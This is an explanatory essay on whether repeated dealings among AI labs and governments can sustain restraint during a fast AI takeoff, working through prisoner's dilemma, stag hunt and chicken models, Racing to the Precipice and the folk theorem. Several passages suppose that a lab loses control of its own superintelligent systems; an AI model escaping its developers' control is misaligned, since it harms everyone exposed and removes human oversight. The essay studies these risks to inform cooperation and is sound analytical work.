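# Race dynamics in a fast AI takeoff: can repeated dealings among labs and governments sustain cooperation?

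## What does the argument claim, and what do its terms mean?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it, with AI systems doing more and more of the research. A feedback loop drives it. A system that can do an AI researcher's job helps build a better one, which does the job faster or more cheaply, and so on. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in the 1960s and called its extreme form an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows how far the loop would run. Each improvement might make the next one easier, or the easy improvements might run out.

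Writers have meant very different things by a fast takeoff. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in that sense would outpace anything in economic history. The scenario *AI 2027*, which a group of forecasters published in 2025, goes from AI that outperforms the best human programmers to superintelligence (AI far better than people at practically all intellectual work) in under a year. For the question of whether rivals can cooperate, it is sensible to call a takeoff fast if it lasts months or less, or about two years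 at most. Bostrom would have called most of that range moderate, but it is fast compared with the time legislatures and treaty negotiators usually need.

The speed of AI progress is separate from its smoothness. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) distinguish discontinuous progress, where one new system equals many years of earlier progress, from progress that is continuous but extremely rapid. Either could give one developer a large lead, but the others have a chance to see that lead growing only if progress is continuous.

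There are few players, because building the most capable models takes enormous amounts of money and computing power. They include companies, or labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the governments of the United States and China. The online essay *diplomacy during ai takeoff* notes that basically every serious scenario treats these two countries as the only ones that matter, and accepts this assumption as mostly valid. It predicts that other states will be at the mercy of whoever controls superintelligence, and so will look for alliances that would survive its arrival. This may underestimate some of them, since labs in both countries have depended on chipmaking machines from a Dutch company and on a Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced chips.

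### The argument from repeated dealings

Restraint here means developing more slowly or more carefully than one could, on the expectation that rivals will do the same. A lab shows restraint when it delays a release to finish safety tests, or holds off on training a larger model. A breach means pressing ahead when the others had agreed on restraint or had reason to expect it. Askell and colleagues define cooperation more narrowly, as keeping investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, and defection as letting it fall below that level. By their definition, two labs can cooperate on safety while competing as hard as ever on research. They acknowledge that the line between cooperation and defection is blurry, because care comes in degrees, a company that misjudges a danger can defect without intending to, and a vague agreement leaves room for honest dispute about whether anyone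 has broken it.

In a single encounter, a lab that wants to win may do best by pressing ahead whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The argument from repeated dealings is that rivals deal with each other more than once, which can give even a lab that wants to win a reason to hold back. Its steps are as follows.

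1. A takeoff takes time. Even a fast one lasts long enough for labs and governments to make a series of decisions about how quickly to proceed.
2. The same actors make those decisions throughout, and each acts partly in reaction to the others.
3. They remember conduct. How a lab or a government behaved in the spring affects how the others treat it in the autumn.
4. A breach now therefore costs its author some of the restraint that the others would have shown later.
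5. Where that later loss is larger than the immediate gain, restraint pays, even for an actor that cares only about its own success.

The argument's main attraction is that it doesn't require goodwill. But it shows only that restraint can be rational under these premises. Mutual racing can be rational too, if each side expects the other to race. Askell and colleagues make the related observation that trust and distrust both move in cycles, because a company that shows its rival more trust or distrust gives the rival grounds to respond in kind.

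Repeated dealings should be counted in rounds. A round is a period in which each side acts, learns what the other did, and can respond. It has no fixed length. If two labs learn what the other has been training only when a model is released, they get one round per release, however many months pass between releases. Inspectors with access to both labs could shorten the round to weeks. So the length of a takeoff doesn't by itself determine how many rounds it contains, and premise 1 alone doesn't settle much.

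The other premises also need something more before the conclusion follows, and spelling out what they need yields four conditions.

1. **The same actors meet again.** Premises 1 and 2 supply this only if nobody drops out, merges with a rival or gets so far ahead that it no longer has to deal with the rest.
2. **Each sees what the other did.** Premise 3 speaks of memory, and nobody can remember a breach that they never learned of.
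3. **Each can respond in a way that hurts or helps.** Without this, premise 4 fails. A rival that knows about the breach, resents it and can do nothing about it imposes no cost.
4. **Later rounds matter enough to outweigh the gain from a breach now.** This is premise 5 restated as a demand on the facts. An actor that doubts there will be a next round, or that expects to take the whole prize in this one, has little reason to hold back.

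The argument needs all four. Each is a factual matter about labs, governments and the takeoff, so models of AI races, experiments, and the conduct of companies and states can be evidence for or against it.

### Early statements

A 2019 paper by Askell and colleagues, three researchers then at OpenAI, already contained both the argument and the chief objection to it. They start from the claim that when one company cuts safety spending to move faster, it improves its own expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which pushes the others to cut too. To find out what would make companies hold back, they model a game in which two companies choose once, simultaneously, whether to cooperate or defect. From this game they derive five factors that favour cooperation. One is each company's confidence that the other will cooperate, and the remaining four concern the payoffs.

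The *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of AI safety research edited by Rohin Shah, published a review of the paper around the end of September 2019. The reviewer, who signed only as Nicholas, thought the game was too simple to represent AI development, which takes place over time and will probably involve the same companies interacting again and again. He wrote that iterated games, which the same players play repeatedly, "have very different dynamics", and he hoped that later work would examine whether the paper's recommendations would still hold in such games.

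This is a fair criticism of the model, though the paper partly anticipated it. Askell and colleagues say that a real race to the bottom on safety "would unfold over many interactions", and that repetition generally makes such problems easier because players have a reason to cooperate early, both to establish trust and to avoid retaliation. On their view, a one-shot model errs towards pessimism, so anything that helps cooperation there should also help in the repeated case. But the paper does not do the work Nicholas asked for, which is to show how much repetition helps and when it stops helping.

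In 2019, a commenter on the newsletter's page raised the second of the four conditions. If the players never learn what the others did in earlier rounds, a repeated game is the same as a game played once. The commenter suggested adding transparency as a sixth factor, so that companies could verify that the others were being careful.

Three years later, Stafford and Trager (2022) made the same complaint about the study of races between states. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, they object that many models of arms and technology races are static and have "finite, known endpoints". Real arms competition has no predetermined end, and its length depends partly on what the competitors do. A model with a fixed end cannot be used to study whether the threat of mutual defection could sustain a bargain.

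Their second complaint is at least as important, and it is a bigger problem for the argument from repeated dealings. The standard models of repeated games allow for retaliation but not for stocks of weapons or knowledge that carry over from one period to the next. A player who suffers a breach in those models faces the same game again in the next round, whereas in a technology race that player starts the next round further behind. Stafford and Trager apply this to a simple deal in which the leader pays the laggard not to race. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer race effectively, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and refuses the deal from the start. Their alternative is for the leader to share some of its technology, which keeps the laggard close enough that its threat to resume racing stays credible. The parties may therefore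 have to maintain the third condition deliberately as the race goes on.

### The single-round view

On the opposing view, the first lab or government to reach a fast AI takeoff ends the game. If so, the game has in effect only one round, and it makes no difference that the players have dealt with each other before or would like to again.

One reason for this view is the speed of progress. Askell and colleagues concede in a footnote that if progress is rapid, even without a sudden jump, responsible development "may be more like a one-shot game than an iterated game", which reduces the incentive to cooperate. Regulation, liability and rivals might be too slow to catch up.

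The other route is through the size of the prize, and it does not depend on speed. Bostrom's term for the prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. An actor with that advantage need not fear retaliation, because nobody else can retaliate. An actor could gain it after a takeoff of ten years or ten weeks. Speed makes this more likely, though, because the gaps between competitors would tend to widen in a very rapid race, a point that Askell and colleagues also make. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, similarly suggests that rapid jumps in capability might favour a single dominant actor, but it leaves open whether to expect such jumps.

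The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) sets out the case most fully. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks.) Overfishing and climate change also tempt each party to defect, the post argues, but cooperation there gets easier over time. Cooperators can punish defectors over many rounds, the damage is easy to see, and the gain from defecting shrinks as the resource runs down. AI capability does not run down with use, an early lead compounds, and a rival's lead or neglect of safety is largely invisible from outside. In the most pessimistic models of the race, "whoever gets there first locks in". Nuclear weapons seem a better precedent for cooperation over an enormous prize, but each nuclear power could absorb a first strike and still retaliate. A country that comes second to controllable superintelligence may be unable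 to retaliate. The post adds that these claims can drive a race even if they are false, so long as the people deciding whether to race believe them.

Some analysts assume the game has only one round. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes two companies or countries, each deciding whether to press a button that starts recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems design their own successors. Neither side has a later move in which to respond to the other's choice. This model suits the last decision in a takeoff better than the months of smaller decisions that lead up to it.

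*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even if an intelligence explosion is likely, it is unclear whether the leader would gain a decisive advantage. Cyberattacks, or the threat of them, could keep a front-runner from rushing ahead, although AI might help the front-runner defend itself. A rapid explosion would also raise the risk that the leader loses control of its own systems. *Why AGI is not like climate change* treats this risk as the strongest objection to its own case, because winning the race is only worthwhile if the winner can control what it builds, and racing makes that less likely.

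Askell and colleagues regard the case that AI development has a definitive endpoint as speculative, and suggest that it could instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead. This helps the argument from repeated dealings less than one might hope, because they also cite economic research in which perpetual races tend to collapse into a monopoly held by the leader, which leaves no rival to cooperate with.

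### Three relations in which repetition could work

The players deal with one another in three different ways, and the four conditions are not equally demanding in each.

Labs interact often, since they watch each other's releases, hire each other's staff and read each other's safety research. A lab can answer a breach by speeding up, by dropping a safety commitment of its own or by no longer sharing what it knows about dangers. These responses are poorly targeted when there are more than two competitors, since a lab that speeds up to punish one rival also hurts those that kept their commitments. Industries have sometimes regulated themselves. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, with Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme that observers generally rate as less successful. They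 think the nuclear body may have done better because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties.

Few states are in the race, they last, and they have many ways to hurt or help each other, such as export controls on chips. But no court could enforce a bargain between them. Clifton's agenda lists this inability to make credible commitments among the standard explanations of why rational states go to war. The prospect of future dealings is one of the few substitutes for a court, so the argument matters most between states, and a lead that ended future dealings would do the most damage there.

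A state also deals with its own labs, on very unequal terms. It can fine them, license them and in the extreme case nationalise them, while they can withhold information or threaten to move abroad. Askell and colleagues expect a company to take more care over safety if it looks far enough ahead and knows it will face the same regulators and customers again. But a government competing with another country may want its labs to win, which makes its threat to punish them for racing hard to believe. The same doubt applies when it promises restraint to a foreign rival, because its companies would have to carry out most of that promise.

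## Is a single round of the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Game theorists call a single round of a repeated game the stage game. Its payoffs determine how much a lab gains by breaking an agreement, and the losses it expects in later rounds have to outweigh that gain. People usually take the stage game to be a prisoner's dilemma, in which a lab gains by pressing ahead while its rival holds back. If a lab gains nothing by doing so, it only needs to be confident that its rival will hold back too.

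### Three candidate games

In the tables below, two labs or two governments each choose restraint or breach. The first number in a cell is the payoff to the player on the left, and the second is the payoff to the rival. The numbers are invented, and all three tables use the same ones in different arrangements.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival: restraint | Rival: breach |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
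| Breach | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player does better by breaching whatever the rival does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival also breaches. So both players breach and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This table fits players who believe the advantage of being first outweighs the extra danger of hurrying, but who would still prefer that nobody hurried.

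Stag hunt:

| | Rival: restraint | Rival: breach |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Breach | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The name "stag hunt" comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. Each player does best by matching the other's choice, so mutual restraint and mutual breach are both Nash equilibria, meaning neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. The table fits players who think hurrying is so dangerous that even winning that way wouldn't be worth it. They would still join a race that was going to happen anyway, because staying out wouldn't remove the danger.

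Chicken:

| | Rival: restraint | Rival: breach |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Breach | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each hopes that the other will swerve. Each driver's best choice is the opposite of the other's. A single round of the AI race fits this game if two hurried projects are far more dangerous than one, so that a player facing a reckless rival would rather lose than add to the danger.

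Repetition affects each game differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, it deters a breach only if the player who commits it loses more later than the 2 points gained now. In the stag hunt, nobody is tempted to exploit a restrained rival, and early rounds are mainly useful as evidence of what the rival intends. In chicken, repetition could do harm, since a player with a reputation for never giving way gets 5 when the rival gives way and settles for 1.

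### Safety traded for speed

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. If there isn't, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

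*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the result for the case where every team knows every other team's capability. If the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e. To see why, suppose the leader's safety is s. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth just under s − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up is content to lose as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so this is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and enmity of 0.4, the chance of disaster is 50%.

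Adding teams raises the risk of disaster, because the two at the front tend to be closer together. When the maximum capability is 0.5 and enmity is at its highest, Bova and colleagues' formula gives an average risk of 83% with two teams and 92% with five. Halving the enmity lowers the two-team figure to 67%. The model's assumptions produce these high numbers, so they are useful for comparing races but not as forecasts.

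The most surprising result in *Racing to the precipice* is that information also increases the danger, because teams take more risk when they know more about one another. This does not contradict the second of the four conditions for cooperation, that each side sees what the other did. The teams in this model learn how strong their rivals are before making their only choice, but never learn how a rival behaved in time to respond. Inspectors could avoid the problem if they confirmed a lab's restraint without revealing how close it was to the lead, although it may be hard to learn one without the other.

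For two equally capable teams, the model has the logic of a prisoner's dilemma. If both choose full safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 1 − e/2. Either team can instead win for certain and get almost 1 by cutting its safety very slightly. The other can then undercut it, and so on until no safety is left. Fear of disaster doesn't stop them, because each cut adds so little danger.

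### Does the prize outweigh the danger?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines when a race between two countries for AGI is a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, both countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects risk mitigation. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

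A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − x. Being first rather than second is worth A − B. So acceleration pays against a restrained rival if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If its rival accelerates, a country always does better by accelerating too, because both countries bear the cost either way. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when the inequality holds. When c is larger than the left-hand side, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call by the more general name "coordination game."

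The paper dismisses chicken as unrealistic within its model. This conclusion depends on c being the same whether one country accelerates or both do, an assumption the paper lists among the model's limitations. An example shows why the assumption matters. If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, accelerating against a restrained rival gains 12 before costs. One country's payoffs are then as follows.

| Cost of acceleration | Both baseline | Accelerates alone | Baseline alone | Both accelerate | Game |
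|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in every case | 70 | 77 | 53 | 65 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20 in every case | 70 | 62 | 38 | 50 | Stag hunt |
| 5 if one accelerates, 20 if both do | 70 | 77 | 53 | 50 | Chicken |

Informed people's estimates of the danger from AI differ by much more than the factor of four between these costs. Players can use the model to work out which game their beliefs imply, but not to decide which beliefs to hold.

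A two-player model also leaves out the structure of the industry. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' finding about the number of teams.

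Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In smaller markets, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Presumably a firm that dropped out would lose its chance at the prize and gain little safety, because it would still be exposed to the danger its rivals created. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Consolidation, limits on resources, commitment devices and the entry of a cautious public developer can each improve outcomes in some environments.

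All of these models assume that moving first is an advantage. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, agree that this advantage can lead to premature deployment, but they find that firms may also delay to learn from their rivals' experiments. In that case each firm wants another to go first. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, deny that the United States and China are in a race, or that such a race would be worth running.

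### The case for a stag hunt

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay posted on the online forum LessWrong in August 2026, a philosophy teacher replies to two people who think no agreement could hold. One is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that arms control around superintelligence would be extremely unstable because either side could easily break out of an agreement. The other, Hunter Ash, argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but that for people who fear AI, building it is the same act as firing it. Ash concluded that, because the loser of the race could not retaliate, deterrence would fail unless the probability of doom were well above 50%.

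The essay's reply is based on a small model. Winning with an AI that remains under control is worth W, and losing to such an AI is worth −W. Doom is worth −D, and the winner loses control with probability q. If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone gets W with probability 1 − q and −D with probability q, so it does better not to build if qD > (1 − q)W, or equivalently if q > W/(W + D).

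Ash's 50% threshold is right only if doom is exactly as bad as victory is good. The threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt. How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect the threshold, because a player deciding whether to exploit a restrained rival doesn't risk losing to that rival.

How bad it is to lose does affect how much trust restraint requires. Suppose that doom is nine times as bad as victory is good and that q is 20%. The essay's payoffs imply that a player should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do so. If losing were three times as bad as victory is good, the figure would be 62%. When q is close to the 10% threshold, a player would need to be almost certain that its rival would hold back. The essay acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part of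 any agreement. It also reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have given probabilities of doom of 10% or more. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, an estimate of exactly 10% is on the boundary between the two games.

Restraint in this essay means that nobody builds superintelligence, so a lone builder goes from no chance of winning to a very good one. In RAND's model, both countries continue at the baseline pace under restraint, so a country that breaks the agreement only improves its existing odds of winning. Members may therefore be less tempted to break an agreement to go slower than an agreement to stop. But breaking the slower agreement probably also adds less danger, so it isn't obvious which would be easier to keep.

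*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. From these assumptions, Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers. First, a rival who expects the project to make its nuclear deterrent worthless has reason to attack before the project is finished. Second, an AI able to overpower every other military and every other AI must have improved extremely fast, and fast improvement is the hardest kind to control. Third, the few people in charge of such a system could use it against their own country's democracy, which the race was meant to protect. They conclude that racing is self-defeating and that the situation is a trust dilemma, also called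 a stag hunt.

They illustrate this with payoffs that strongly favour restraint: mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and restraint against a racing rival 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will. They also give a less encouraging example, in which the United States believes that there is a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, it builds. So a fairly small amount of distrust is enough to start a race that both sides would prefer to avoid.

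Their criticism also applies only to people who accept the assumptions. A government that expects a large but not decisive advantage has less reason to fear a pre-emptive attack, and it may still want to be first.

### Players who doubt the danger

Players act on their own estimates of the danger, right or wrong. A lab leader who puts the risk at 2% is in a prisoner's dilemma even if doom would be nine times as bad as victory is good. A leader who thinks other labs would lose control of a superintelligence but his own wouldn't is in one too. The value of winning is also open to dispute. One commenter on the LessWrong essay pointed out that winning might be worth as much as doom costs, or more, and that superintelligence might let an individual leader live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age.

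A single optimist can be enough to prevent cooperation. Suppose one player puts the risk of doom at 2% and the other at 20%, and both think doom is nine times as bad as victory is good. The optimist will build no matter what the pessimist does. The pessimist would prefer that neither build, but it expects the optimist to build, so it builds too. Abraham and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that both countries have the same perceptions, and they say that relaxing this assumption would change the game. Askell and colleagues expected the problem to arise among companies. If a less cautious company thinks it would lose little by failing to reciprocate, they argued, cautious companies have less reason to trust it and more to fear if it gets ahead.

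According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. This is plausible, but it wouldn't prove that they were in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player in a stag hunt will also race if it expects its rival to. Observers can't tell just from seeing two countries race whether each wants to exploit the other or only fears being exploited.

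Another problem for the stag hunt view is that breaches come in degrees. The two-by-two tables treat a breach as one large step that brings all of the danger. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team can overtake an equal rival with a tiny cut in safety, though the model exaggerates this by letting the slightest difference in score decide the winner. Still, a lab that would never start an all-out race might skip a week of testing to release first. Small breaches could therefore be a prisoner's dilemma even where a full-scale race would be a stag hunt.

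The game played in each round probably differs between pairs of players and changes as they revise their estimates of the danger. It is safer to plan for a prisoner's dilemma than for a stag hunt because, as Askell and colleagues observe, any change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse isn't true.

### Changing the payoffs

Askell and colleagues tie each of their five factors to a cell of the payoff table or to trust, which they define as the probability, p, that a player assigns to its rival's cooperation. A player should hold back if it expects a higher payoff from restraint than from breach. With the numbers in the prisoner's dilemma table above, restraint is worth 3p and breach is worth 5p + (1 − p), so breach is worth more for every value of p. The next table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

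| Factor | Change | Resulting game | Restraint pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises, payoffs stay the same | Prisoner's dilemma | Never |
| Shared upside | Mutual restraint: 3 becomes 6 | Stag hunt | p is above 1/2 |
| Low exposure | Restraint against a breach: 0 becomes 2 | Chicken | p is below 1/3 |
| Low advantage | Breach against restraint: 5 becomes 2 | Stag hunt | p is above 1/2 |
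| Shared downside | Mutual breach: 1 becomes −1 | Chicken | p is below 1/3 |

Greater trust that a rival will hold back doesn't encourage restraint unless the payoffs also change. Lower exposure (a smaller loss from holding back while the rival breaches) and a worse shared downside (greater harm if both breach) make restraint more attractive against a rival who breaches, but neither reduces the temptation to exploit one who holds back. When either change is large enough, the game becomes chicken, and more trust then makes restraint less likely. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote about anti-coordination games, which include chicken.

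Many real measures change two payoffs at once, which can make them much more effective. For example, a fine for neglecting safety applies whether or not a company's rivals are careful. A fine worth 3 points would lower the payoffs from breach in the prisoner's dilemma from 5 and 1 to 2 and −2, and restraint would then be the better choice at any level of trust. Customers who pay more for safe products can have a similar effect by raising both payoffs from restraint.

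Sharing the prize makes losing the race less bad. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which firms promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. In their extension of the 2013 model, a pledge acts like lower enmity. Suppose firms pledge half the windfall and regard the donated money as 60% as good as winning it themselves. If the race began with maximum enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.2 could then raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.32. Making the pledge credible is difficult, because a firm that had won such a prize might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

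Repeating the game can change its payoffs without any outside party. Askell and colleagues note that expected reciprocity makes mutual restraint today more valuable and expected retaliation makes a breach less valuable. A prisoner's dilemma that the same players expect to repeat may therefore have payoffs more like those of a stag hunt.

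## How can the prospect of meeting again make restraint rational?

Whether the later losses from a breach outweigh the immediate gain depends partly on the discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives the next round relative to this one. It reflects both impatience and doubt about whether there will be a next round. A lab that values a payoff in the next round at 90% of the same payoff now, and thinks a next round is 60% likely, has a discount factor of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

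Game theorists use standard letters for the four payoffs. T is the payoff for breaching while the rival holds back, R for mutual restraint, P for mutual breach, and S for holding back while the rival breaches. In the prisoner's dilemma table above, they are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

### The threshold for permanent retaliation

A player using a trigger strategy holds back until its rival stops doing so. In the harshest version, usually called grim trigger, the player never holds back again. Suppose both labs follow this strategy.

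- A lab that always holds back gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total.
- A lab that breaches gets T now and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good as a breach if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.8, holding back is worth 15 and a breach is worth 9. At 0.4, holding back is worth 5 and a breach is worth about 5.7. S doesn't appear in the formula because a lab considering a breach expects its rival to hold back.

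Now suppose a breach might win the race, so T is 20. The threshold rises to 17/19, or about 0.89. If players discounted the future only because the next round might not happen, a threshold of 0.5 would mean an average of two rounds, and 0.89 would mean nine and a half. A harsher threat wouldn't help, because a player can always get at least P by racing, so no strategy can sustain mutual restraint in every round below the threshold. The change at the threshold can be abrupt. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a prisoner's dilemma in which players with a discount factor below one half can only breach in every round, while at exactly one half they can hold back forever.

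A prize of 20 also makes mutual restraint worse for both labs than taking turns at winning. Taking turns would give each lab an average of about 10 a round instead of 3, and the threat of permanent racing would sustain it at a discount factor of only about 0.05. But each winner would have to let the other lab win the next round, and a winner with a decisive strategic advantage would have no reason to do that. In a takeoff, the players would therefore have to share the prize some other way.

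### Tit for tat

Tit for tat is a more forgiving rule. It begins with restraint and then copies whatever the rival did in the previous round. Its forgiveness creates a new temptation, which is to breach, hold back for a round while the rival retaliates, and then breach again. This yields T, S, T, S and so on, and it is no better than steady restraint only if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

With the original payoffs this is 2/3, so tit for tat needs more patient players than permanent retaliation does. With T at 20 it is 17/3. A discount factor cannot exceed 1, so tit for tat cannot deter a breach with that payoff, however patient the players are.

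In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) note that two players using tit for tat are not in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning one in which every threat would be worth carrying out if the occasion arose. Suppose lab A breaches once and both labs then keep following the rule. Lab B retaliates, A retaliates in the next round, and B's payoffs alternate between 5 and 0. If B lets the first breach pass, both labs return to 3 a round. At a discount factor of 0.8, retaliating is worth 13.9 to B and forgiving is worth 15. B prefers to forgive whenever the discount factor is above 2/3, the same range in which the threat of retaliation would have deterred A. If A realises this, it has less reason to fear retaliation.

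### Permanent racing is an equilibrium too

The general result is a family of theorems called the folk theorem, because game theorists knew it informally before anyone published a proof. James Friedman proved in 1971 that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to some equilibrium of the stage game, by threatening to return to that equilibrium for good if anyone deviates. Fudenberg and Maskin's version covers any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it, and the punishers must still want to carry out the punishment.

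In a two-player prisoner's dilemma the extension adds nothing, because mutual breach is already the worst one player can do to the other. It matters more in other games and in larger groups, where punishers may need a reward for punishing. Manea (2016) explains in *Repeated Games* that the scheme fails if the punisher and the offender have identical payoffs, because any punishment would then hurt both equally.

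The folk theorem is weaker support for cooperation than it seems, because it allows so many outcomes. If one lab always holds back and the other presses ahead in every second round, their average payoffs are 1.5 and 4. Both are better off than in a permanent race, so patient players could sustain this arrangement as well as an equal one. They could also race forever, since neither side gains by holding back if it expects the other to race in every round whatever happens. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) studies people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI. The game's discount factor is 0.8, well above the 0.35 needed to sustain restraint, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as it is in every repeated prisoner's dilemma.

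The next table shows why expectations matter so much. It gives the total value of the repeated game at a discount factor of 0.8, for players who choose between permanent retaliation and racing from the start.

| | Rival: permanent retaliation | Rival: always race |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation | 15, 15 | 4, 9 |
| Always race | 9, 4 | 5, 5 |

The repeated game is a stag hunt, although each round is a prisoner's dilemma. A player should begin with restraint if it thinks there is more than a one in seven chance that its rival will too. At a discount factor of 0.55, just above the threshold, the required chance is 69%, so restraint in such a race takes a good deal of trust.

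Laboratory experiments fit this picture fairly well. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many of them and found that people cooperate more often when cooperation can be an equilibrium. In an earlier study, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2007), they found that subjects cooperated less as they gained experience if cooperation could not be an equilibrium. But even when it could be, subjects learned to cooperate only if the reward for it and the importance of the future were high enough.

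So something else must determine which equilibrium the players reach. An agreement can do this even if no court will enforce it, because each side then knows what the other expects. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, studies players who can talk before they choose their strategies. He derives a separate critical discount factor for this case and finds that it helps predict cooperation in the laboratory.

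Without an agreement, players may settle on a focal point, which is an option that stands out to both. A published limit on the computing power used in a training run could serve as one, but "be responsible" probably couldn't, because each side would interpret it differently.

A lab's first move can also shift expectations. With the payoffs used here, a lab that holds back in the first round against a racing rival scores one point less than if it had raced, and it can race from then on. That loss is small if the game stays the same afterwards, but in a technology race the lab may also fall behind permanently.

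### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Retaliating by racing also hurts the retaliator. Once a rival has broken an agreement for good, the retaliator gets 1 point by racing and 0 by holding back alone, but it would get 3 if both sides resumed cooperation. If racing endangers everyone, retaliation also increases the danger to the retaliator.

In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) argue that the chance to renegotiate undermines the threat of permanent retaliation. After a breach, one player could propose that they overlook it and carry on. If both believe that cooperation is sustainable, it is hard to see why they would give it up forever because one of them cheated once. A player who expects such a proposal has little reason to fear the punishment, so cooperation that depends on that threat may never begin.

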